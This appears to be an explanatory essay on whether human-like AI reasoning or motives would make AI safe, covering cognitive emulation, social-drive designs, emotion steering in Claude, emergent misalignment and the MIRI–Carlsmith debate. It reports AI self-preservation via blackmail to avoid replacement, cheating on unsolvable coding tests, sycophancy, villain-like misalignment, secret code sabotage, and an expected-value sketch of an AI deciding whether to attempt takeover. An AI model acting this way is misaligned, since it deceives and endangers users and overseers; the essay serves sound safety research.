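We know how human reasoning fails, but this helps only if an AI fails in the same ways and about as often. In the game with hidden prizes, for instance, people usually accepted the default, but several models always did. A safeguard designed for a human tendency might be too weak for a model that has it in an extreme form.

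### Which kind of AI people say they want

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AIs. One couldn't accurately explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained them accurately, and its designers had made it reason as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. The researchers told participants to assume all three were equally accurate.

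About 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. A statistically significant majority chose it for five of 16 specific uses, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating medical care, deciding who gets bail and choosing military targets. People were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

The survey also asked in more detail about self-driving cars and kidney transplants. Most people considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter considered this very desirable. Participants also ranked different versions of the AI. Between two versions they could understand, the one that reasoned like a human but that they couldn't modify ranked higher than the one that reasoned like a machine and that they could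 modify.

These answers are good evidence that many people care about how an AI reaches serious decisions, but the wording probably increased the preference. "Thoughtful" and "informed" sound positive and "foreign" sounds negative, so some participants may have been choosing good reasoning over strange reasoning. Assuming equal accuracy also leaves out differences that matter for safety, since two systems that are right 95% of the time can differ greatly in how bad their mistakes are and whether anyone notices them.

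Keswani and colleagues mainly argue that people may refuse to delegate important decisions to an AI that reasons differently from humans. This is a claim about adoption, and if the AI is unreliable, greater willingness to use it increases the risk.

Their proposal also raises the question of which human reasoning to copy. They describe a hiring manager who sincerely values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI that copied the manager's actual reasoning would reproduce this bias. One that followed the manager's ideals might make better decisions, but its errors would be harder to predict from experience with hiring managers' mistakes.

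People also don't require a decision-maker to reason exactly as they do. In research on military medicine that Keswani and colleagues cite, medics were willing to delegate decisions to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favored their own group. This suggests that users could accept an AI that differed from them in many ways, as long as it avoided certain kinds of reasoning.

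### A second opinion should be different

When an AI checks a person's work, human-like errors are a disadvantage. Suppose a document contains 1,000 faults, and a human reviewer and an AI each miss 100 of them. If their misses are unrelated, only about 10 faults get past both. That number rises to 55 if their error consistency is 0.5. If the AI misses exactly the same faults as the person, its review catches nothing new.

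The benefit of a reviewer that reasons differently depends on people heeding its warnings. In the first case, the AI finds 90 faults that the person missed. If the person dismisses half of those warnings because the reasoning seems strange, the number of missed faults rises from 10 to 55. That is no better than the result with a more human-like AI whose warnings the person always accepts.

Experiments show both sides of this trade-off. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept contrary advice from an aid whose errors resembled theirs. But less similar aids had more influence overall because they disagreed with people more often. Keswani and colleagues cite work in which AI with a different approach caught errors that people missed and improved the team's results. They also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found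 that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Differences in errors therefore make it possible to catch mistakes, but people often fail to do so.

An AI can offer both benefits by finding a fault with any method and then giving evidence that a person can check. If a program finds that a bridge design fails under a certain load, an engineer can recalculate the effect of that load without knowing how the program found the fault. This works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and less well for questions like whether a business plan is wise.

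### Rules made for people

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, based much of its case on existing institutions. In February 2023 it argued that people have long experience building systems that are broadly safe when the participants have human abilities, and that laws implicitly depend on the limits of those abilities. An AI kept within the same limits could therefore work under existing rules.

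Some rules rely on people being different from one another. A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or both be dishonest. But two copies of one model may both approve a bad transfer for the same reason. In the potion game, separate runs of a model resembled each other far more than different people did. Making the model reason like a person wouldn't solve this, since two copies of one person would have the same problem.

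Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted that human institutions are safe even when humans staff them. Dai pointed out that company leaders are in a race to build AI, that some organizations founded to make AI safe have joined it, and that Conjecture itself cited the race as its reason for withholding technical details. Another reader replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times.

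The reply is fair, but it fits some dangers better than others. Regulators learned about bad food from many separate poisonings, none of which threatened everyone. They couldn't learn in the same way from a single, irreversible AI disaster. Conjecture claimed only that we know better where human thinking works tolerably well and where its failures stay within acceptable limits, not that humans are inherently safe.

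### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture proposed building AI systems that reason like humans, an approach it called cognitive emulation. A chess player built this way, for example, would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Conjecture aimed to make these systems' abilities predictable and limited, which it considered a far simpler problem than giving them good values. It didn't expect their values to be good enough for them to run unsupervised.

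The emulation was of thought processes rather than neurons, so the match would be at what Marr called the algorithmic level. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what a human mind would logically do and nothing unexpected happened in the background. A scanned copy of a brain might also behave like the person scanned, but we would have to trust the scanning process, because the copy would be as hard to understand as any large neural network.

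Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. This includes most machine learning and a lot of human intuition. Designers would use as little of it as possible and record where and why they used it. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default and makes programmers label any section where they switch off that protection.

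Suppose a company wants to automate its review of expense claims. It could train one large network to read each claim and approve or reject it. A system in the style of cognitive emulation might instead use a small language model to read the amount and category from the receipt, ordinary code to compare them with the company's limits, and a person to handle unclear cases. Only the reading step contains Magic, and an engineer can test that step separately.

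Understanding the parts was supposed to let designers keep the whole system within the human range of ability. With large networks, designers often can't tell in advance what the system will be able to do. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. Conjecture also proposed testing whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or greatly changing how it behaves. A system that failed this test might just be a slightly fancier version of the AI Conjecture was trying to avoid.

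Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) lists four things that cognitive emulation avoids: unlimited scaling of models, autonomous agents or swarms, large black boxes, and unsupervised end-to-end training. Users could read and edit the system's reasoning steps. Conjecture accepts that the result would be less powerful than a superintelligence, and says the main danger would shift from misalignment to misuse, since a careless or malicious user could still cause a catastrophe.

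### Human-like or just understandable?

Chess shows a tension in the proposal between reasoning like a human and being easy to inspect. A strong player looks a few moves ahead but relies heavily on a sense of which positions are good, and can't fully explain that sense. A faithful emulation of that player would therefore contain a lot of Magic. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, relied on massive search and hand-written rules, so engineers could inspect its methods even though no person plays that way.

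A system can therefore be human-like or understandable without being both. Most of the safety in cognitive emulation comes from building a system out of parts that people can test. Human reasoning is a useful guide to what those parts should be, because people already know how to divide many tasks into steps. But if a method unlike human reasoning is simple and well understood, replacing it with a human one wouldn't make the system easier to check.

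Readers also complained that the proposal contained too little detail to judge. They asked for an example of an experiment and for evidence that a powerful system could be built this way. Conjecture had withheld the details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI. That is a coherent reason, but outsiders had to take the most important part of the plan on trust.

Another objection was that companies without these limits would build powerful AI first. Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialized human work, and the alternative to AlphaZero, which is stronger and in some ways simpler. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, suggested in a 2023 interview that the company could use its systems to create enormous economic value and trade it for promises not to build more dangerous AI. He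 also expected to work closely with governments to keep the systems secure. The plan therefore depended on the slower method producing something valuable while rivals still had enough reason to trade for it.

Rivals might also copy the system and remove its limits. In the same interview, Leahy said he expected that changing some variables would be a straightforward way to make a cognitive emulation superhumanly intelligent, and that the safety argument would then fail. Someone could also run thousands of copies at high speed without changing how the system reasons. The incentive to do this would be strong, because one system working at human speed can do little that a company couldn't get done by hiring someone. But courts and audits designed for people couldn't keep up, even if each step of the reasoning were human-like.

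### What Conjecture built

By February 2024 the company was "all in" on the idea, Leahy wrote in *Conjecture* (2024), a post marking the company's second anniversary. It was breaking tasks into basic steps and combining language models with ordinary software to perform them. Leahy said these systems could perform the steps with perfect accuracy, and that the company was already working with its first business customers. A cognitive emulation might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time.

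Very high accuracy matters in a system made of many steps. If each step works 99% of the time and errors are independent, a sequence of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. Leahy gave no measurements for the claim of perfect accuracy. A worker that never gets tired or distracted also wouldn't make very human-like errors. This may be an improvement, but it weakens the argument that such a system would fail in familiar ways.

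In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024), Leahy and Alfour put more emphasis on software engineering. They argued that engineers must normally understand a system better before they can make it do more, while AI developers can add abilities by adding data and computing power. By then Conjecture had released Tactics, a platform for building and running AI programs, and an early version of CTAC, a programming language designed around language models.

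The roadmap, subtitled *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, had five phases, with cognitive emulation as the last. Conjecture had already done some work on it. An earlier phase, still only planned, would replace training on huge amounts of data with "deliberate teaching", in which developers add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it affects the rest of the model, and undo it if something goes wrong.

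The roadmap also described a problem with systems made of readable parts. Voyager, an AI that plays Minecraft, has GPT-4 write small, readable programs for skills such as crafting a chest, and reuses them in later programs. As the collection grew, it filled up with narrow, overlapping skills, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture wanted better tools for keeping such collections in order. Without such tools, someone could approve every program and still not know what the whole system would do.

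The program did not reach its goal. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published results from a swap test or shown a general-purpose system that met its original requirements. The argument for cognitive emulation therefore still rests on its design, without a working example to test it on. The company was small and had many other projects, so this outcome doesn't prove that the idea can't work.

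### Imitating a person, with a limit on the risk

An AI can also stay close to human behavior without anyone understanding how it works. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed a mathematical method for this in 2021. Their imitator observes a person's actions, considers many possible models of that person, and keeps the ones that have predicted the person well. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

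The example below uses invented numbers for an assistant that handles email, with two models still in the running.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Save a draft | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Delete the message | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | 15% |

If either model is right, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would. The rule also protects against a model that predicts well for a year and then suddenly assigns a 100% chance to wiring money to a stranger. As long as an accurate model is still under consideration, the imitator uses that model's much lower probability and asks for help.

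Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on how likely it can be with the imitator. They also proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The result doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance, and it depends on the imitator acting like the person, whether or not it also reasons like one.

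The proof assumes that one of the candidates is an accurate model of the person, and considering enough candidates to make that likely would take an impractical amount of computation. Pretraining also teaches language models to imitate people, but it doesn't include the rule of taking the lowest probability or asking the person when candidate models disagree. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever works, including actions no person would have taken.

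Even a perfect imitator couldn't do much of what people want from advanced AI. It could save an expert's time, but it wouldn't find a proof or a drug that the expert would never have found. Its safety would also depend on the person it copied, because the guarantee covers only events that would have been unlikely with that person in charge.

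## Would an AI that reasons like a human also have good motives?

Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to be safe without relying on good values. Others hope that human-like reasoning could also give an AI good values. People sometimes reason their way to new moral commitments. Someone might work through an argument about animal suffering and stop eating meat, even though they enjoy it and nobody rewards them for giving it up. An AI that reasoned the same way might also reach ethical conclusions and act on them.

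People behave ethically for several reasons, including empathy, social pressure, moral reasoning and their own experience of suffering, and nobody knows how to build all of these into a machine. In *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*, Campolo (2021) conjectures that reasoning would be enough to make an AI behave ethically if it had learned a great deal about the world from ordinary language. Its designers wouldn't have to specify human values, because they would build it to ask itself whether anything in the world is valuable, as some people do, and to act on its answer.

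Whether an AI could reason its way to moral conclusions depends on what makes moral claims true. If cruelty is wrong only because of how people feel about it, an AI without those feelings has no reason to conclude that it is wrong, so it would need human feelings as well as human reasoning. If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels, very different minds might agree about it, because any good reasoner could find the answer, just as Claude and a schoolchild both get 95 for 36 + 59 by different methods. Either way, it doesn't matter much whether the AI's procedure is human.

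The AI would also have to care about its conclusion. Some philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. Others think a person can make that judgment and feel no reluctance at all. If they are right, an AI could reason very well about ethics and still do harm.

Campolo proposes testing the conjecture by building several such AIs with different designs and starting knowledge. If they all concluded that consciousness has value and that suffering is worth reducing, the conjecture would probably be right. If they all concluded that nothing matters, morality would probably depend on human feelings. But AIs that learned from human writing have already encountered the claim that suffering is bad, so they might agree only because they are repeating it.

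An AI that leaned toward the second conclusion might still behave well. Suppose it is 90% sure that nothing matters. If nothing matters, it loses nothing by reducing suffering, so it could act on the 10% chance that something does. As Campolo notes, this depends on how the AI combines moral views it holds with different degrees of confidence.

### Reasoning without caring

The main objection is that humans aren't aligned by default. A psychopath can understand what other people want, explain why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that people have sophisticated inborn mechanisms that create and preserve concern for others. Herd thinks these mechanisms are weak or absent in the 5% to 10% of people considered psychopathic or sociopathic, and absent in every AI system so far. Strict clinical checklists give a figure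 nearer 1%, but a few clear cases are enough to support the objection.

Psychopaths are good evidence that human-like reasoning can exist without good motives, though they aren't a perfect test, because many of them are also impulsive, which affects their decisions in other ways. This leaves open whether reasoning can improve the motives of someone who already cares about others. For example, a person who cares about their neighbors may realize by thinking about it that strangers matter for the same reasons.

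Reasoning can also make ordinary people worse. Herd thinks psychopaths help to start atrocities, but many of the people who go along have normal social instincts. These people persuade themselves that the victims started the violence or aren't really human, which lets them keep a good opinion of themselves and avoid conflict with their peers. An AI that copied human reasoning closely might also copy this ability to find excuses.

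*Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes another proposal, which is to raise and educate a human-like AI much like a child, in a caring environment. But even very young children will help someone who is struggling to do something, without years of training. A loving home may work because it builds on drives like this that children already have, and the same treatment might do little for a system that has none.

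In 2017 Herd coauthored a more hopeful paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, about AI built to imitate the essential computations of human thought. Herd and coauthors argued that analogies with people are an appropriate way to predict the behavior of this kind of AI, though not of other kinds. They also argued that the basic drives behind social interaction might be both essential for such an AI to develop its abilities and a good starting point for making it friendly. If so, even developers who cared only about intelligence would have a reason to include those drives.

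In 2025, Herd still endorsed much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which had been a compromise with the coauthors. Herd argues that an AI probably won't have human social instincts because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Herd also argues that people with those instincts behave well mostly within a particular kind of society, which wouldn't constrain an AI in the same way. Another reason for doubt is that language models became very capable without anyone designing social drives for them.

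### Designing a conscience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also starts from human kindness, but tries to reproduce the drives behind it instead of the reasoning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a future AI that learns and plans roughly as the human brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, which determines what the AI finds rewarding, much as innate drives make food rewarding to a hungry person. They could write any reward function, but Byrnes assumes that their early attempts would produce a "ruthless sociopath AI" with human-like intelligence and no concern for anyone.

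Byrnes proposes borrowing from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward works similarly but responds to what other people think of us, and over time it leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why Byrnes wants both. An AI is caring for a man who is in pain but wants to stay alert. It can respect his wishes, sedate him into bliss, or sedate him and alter his mind so that he approves.

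| Action | His pleasure | His approval afterward | Total | His approval now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect his wishes | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Sedate him | 9 | −5 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| Sedate him and alter his mind | 9 | 2 | 11 | −5 | 4 |

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would sedate him, because 9 is more than 6. If the AI also counts his later approval, ordinary sedation becomes a bad choice, but altering his mind becomes the best one. The AI respects his wishes only if it cares how its action looks to him as he is now.

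Byrnes thinks people have something like this last kind of motive. They can take pride in how they would appear to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they can't manipulate a cartoon character into admiring them. But Byrnes is unsure whether such pride would last in an AI far more powerful than anyone around it. People may stay honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, and those with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

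The AI would also have to direct its sympathy at the right things. Byrnes believes that faces, voices and ways of moving trigger human sympathy. Without suitable triggers, an AI might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes's plan would copy people selectively. It would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights, and Byrnes doesn't want an AI with teenage angst or a craving for status. The approach answers the psychopath objection better than Campolo's does, because it tries to supply what psychopaths lack. But it rests on a theory of human social drives that is still a sketch, and Byrnes calls finding code that would produce good motives "an unsolved problem".

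### Desperation and calm inside Claude

Today's language models get their social traits in a less controlled way. They learn from text by and about people who have drives such as compassion and self-preservation, though nobody writes those drives into the models directly. If the Assistant is a character drawn from this text, as the persona selection model holds, it could inherit human faults as well as kindness.

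Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for human emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "afraid" pattern became stronger as the dose of painkiller a user mentioned taking rose to a dangerous level, though the rest of the message stayed the same.

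The patterns also affected what the model did. In one set of fictional tests, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that it could prevent this with blackmail. An early version of the model chose blackmail 22% of the time. The researchers then made the patterns for desperation and calm stronger or weaker.

| Change to the model's activity | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
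| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, says that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail in these tests. The two patterns had a similar effect on cheating in programming tasks that had no honest solution. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved the "desperate" pattern from strongly suppressed to strongly boosted.

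A desperate person might also threaten someone or cut corners, so in this respect the model's failings look human. But the results don't support simply removing unpleasant emotions. Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern reduced blackmail, and weakening the "nervous" pattern increased it. With less nervousness, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. Some of what we call anxiety may restrain harmful behavior in both models and people.

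These experiments show that the patterns can change behavior, but not how often they cause misconduct in ordinary use, when nobody is adjusting them. They also don't show that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity. The patterns followed the emotions that mattered to the text at that moment, including the emotions of other characters.

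Human-like failings may be easier to look for. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns linked to desperation or panic as an early warning. Reading the model's written reasoning would not always reveal the problem, because strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes increased cheating while the text stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide the pattern without removing it.

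### Kindness and white lies

Even admirable human traits can cause trouble. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "loving" pattern, Claude became more likely to go along with users' false beliefs. In one case, it encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Weakening the pattern made Claude less agreeable but also harsher.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar problem when they trained five models to sound warmer. They rewrote the models' side of real conversations in a friendlier style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the result. The trained models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and by 11 points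 when the user stated a false belief.

Except for the smallest, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math, so they hadn't simply become less able. The researchers also trained three of the models to sound cold, using the same conversations, and these were mostly at least as accurate as the originals. The two styles may have differed in more than warmth, but the comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the errors.

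People also soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected warm language to go together with this habit in human writing, so that a model trained to sound warm would also learn to soften the truth. Their results fit this explanation, though the researchers didn't trace the habit to particular texts. Developers may be able to train warmth without it. In other experiments, warmth training made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, but less so when the training examples showed warm replies to disagreeable users.

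### Stronger biases than people have

Models can also exaggerate human biases. Many people judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and several models responded to the same moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

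Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might tell one person not to report a friend's tax fraud and another not to keep quiet about it, which is opposite advice. People's answers stayed fairly stable when the wording changed. According to PsyPost, the models also showed both biases on everyday problems from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate, but the human participants didn't.

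People have the omission bias too, but models probably didn't get it from human text. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. Developers teach chatbots to be cautious, which may produce a preference for "no" and for doing nothing. So a model can have a human-looking bias for reasons that have little to do with human psychology.

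All such comparisons are sensitive to small changes in wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They argue that conclusions from earlier studies no longer hold. Cheung and colleagues partly guarded against this by rewording their dilemmas, which is how they found the bias toward "no".

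### How bad advice produces a villain

The most dramatic human failings have appeared in models that researchers trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior. In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 coding examples to train models to write insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). Afterward, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed.

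Greater ability therefore didn't protect the models, and may have helped them draw a broader lesson from the examples. A pretrained model with no assistant training also developed the problem, which counts against the theory that assistant training makes models vulnerable.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, help explain why misbehavior learned in one area spreads to others. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the intended area, but it needs an extra penalty to keep the misbehavior there. General misbehavior fits the training examples better and is more robust to small disturbances. It seems easier for a model to learn to act like someone who means harm than like a decent person who gives bad advice about one subject.

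Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out where this character comes from. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They looked for internal features that had become more active, as OpenAI researchers had done with GPT-4o. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the harmful training had. Suppressing a feature could bring the rate in a model trained on harmful advice back to about 1%.

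Most of the features that caused misconduct concerned gaining power and control, or treating ethics as an obstacle. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful AI. One feature made a model declare that everyone should worship it. Few human wrongdoers talk like this outside fiction, so the model may have learned more from our stories about evil people than from the psychology of real ones.

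But training on the human-written stories that Vetter and colleagues found did not consistently produce broad misconduct, while training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The difference comes either from the question-and-answer format, which shows an assistant behaving badly, or from something about model-written text. Removing every villain from the training data might therefore help less than one would hope, and it would also make the model worse at understanding villains.

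### Decency carries over too

If training on a few bad examples can make a model behave badly in many other situations, training on good ones might improve its behavior broadly too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In their tests, an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and the model did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

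In a separate set of examples, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, without being tempted itself. These examples brought the rate close to zero, matching a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. The quality of the answers mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely.

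This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that ethical reasoning can shape conduct, since the model applied what it had learned to situations unlike those in its training. But it isn't what Campolo had in mind, because the model didn't have to discover its values by reasoning. The constitution supplied them, and the network had already learned from human writing how decent people think and act. The reasoning helped the model extend those values to new cases.

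Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They think the model then relied on what it had learned about AIs in general, much of it from science fiction. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Human culture contains good characters as well as bad ones, and developers have some influence over which ones a model resembles.

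The study by Cheung and colleagues that found amplified biases also offers evidence of decency, because the models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. However, a model gives up nothing by choosing the generous option in a written problem, and people also tend to be more generous when they give up nothing.

The improvement is real but incomplete. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which some leading models still secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. All of these tests also involve models that people can retrain or switch off, so good behavior in them is weak evidence of what a model would do if people couldn't correct it. Byrnes's worry that honesty may depend on the chance of getting caught applies to trained characters too.

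## Does a safe AI need to be human-like at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expect the good behavior of today's models to end once an AI becomes too powerful for anyone to correct. They make their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), breaks their argument into three premises. The first is that current training methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. The second is that such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless. The third is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it most wants. If all three are true, building a superintelligence with current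 methods would be a catastrophe.

### Strange drives and worthless worlds

Many different drives can produce the same behavior in training. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from the owner, and most likely about a mixture of such things. Any of these drives could result in a red barn, but they would lead to very different behavior in a much smarter AI with more options.

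Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, yet most people have no drive to have as many children as possible. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes put into each of a million children. A child normally inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. (Their own figure is half that, because they divide by 46.) Only 51% of more than 1,500 people said yes, though they say not to take the poll too seriously.

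The comparison between AI training and natural selection has a weakness. Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them want it. A language model already has a concept of honesty when developers start training it to be honest. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that training is more like breeding animals. A dog breeder knows which traits to look for and can stop breeding from dogs that bite.

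The AI's favorite world could be worthless even if some of its drives were human-like. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect an AI to come that close to human values, but use the example to show how much one missing value could matter. An AI that cared about people a little might also edit them to suit its other preferences, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

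Part of the worry comes from how optimization works. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between human flourishing and some odd pursuit. It values each unit spent on flourishing at 0.99 and each unit spent on the odd pursuit at 1. Its best plan is to spend nothing on flourishing, even though it values the two almost equally. But if the value of each grows only with the square root of the resources spent on it, the AI's best plan is to spend about 49.5 units on flourishing.

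The harm from slightly wrong values depends on the form those values take. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but thinks nobody has worked this out rigorously. He notes that the usual reasoning also implies that small differences between people's values would be catastrophic. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard changes in our human descendants' values as minor by comparison.

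The remaining premise is about power. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, argues that AI won't stop at human ability, because computers far surpassed top professionals in board games soon after matching them. A superintelligence would also be better than people at science, business and war. Carlsmith objects that the book treats taking over the world as having almost no downside for such an AI. One insatiable drive would give the AI some reason to seize power, but it might have stronger reasons not to.

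Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10, a failed one at −50, and not trying at 0. With an 80% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the AI is better off not trying. With a 99% chance, it is worth 9.4. Security measures that make a takeover less likely to succeed can therefore help even if the AI's motives stay the same, but they help less as the AI becomes more capable.

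### Does learning from people make the motives human?

Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count. He thinks pretraining makes such motives more likely, because a model learns what people mean by helpfulness and honesty before developers reward it for either.

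On another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer this point with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They argue that monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to type the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still won't type it. They add that human concepts might get mixed into an AI's drives without the AI caring about people in the right way.

The experiments on personas support Carlsmith on this point, at least for current models. Models that learned to write insecure code began to act like villains from fiction, which is bad but easy to recognize. Carlsmith observed in late 2025 that AIs caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown mostly did so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had learned. No model had reasoned that it should take over because it was an alien with no use for the world humans want.

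He also complains that pessimists learn from AI's failures but not its successes. Many people became more worried when Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users in 2023. If that was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of similar episodes since should be some evidence that it is easier. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and argues that a theory that makes no testable predictions about AIs before superintelligence can't be proved wrong.

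One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that you would expect good behavior from an AI that cares only about reward, for as long as it can't escape control. This is a fair answer, but if good behavior fits the pessimists' theory as well as bad behavior does, they can't count the bad behavior as strong evidence for it.

Carlsmith also argues that motives need to be human-like only in the overall behavior they produce, not in the network's circuits. Claude adds 36 and 59 by a method that isn't taught in schools and still gets 95. On altered pictures, image networks make mistakes that people wouldn't, yet they recognize most new photographs of cats. An AI could use an equally strange method to decide what its instructions allow and still decide correctly in the cases it encounters.

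### Following instructions or running the universe

Yudkowsky distinguishes two goals for alignment. A sovereign AI would have such good values that people could let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but accepts correction and shutdown. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce a sovereign AI that deserves this trust. But he thinks no one should try to build one, because even a sovereign with perfect values would take control from people. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely and can help researchers make later systems safe.

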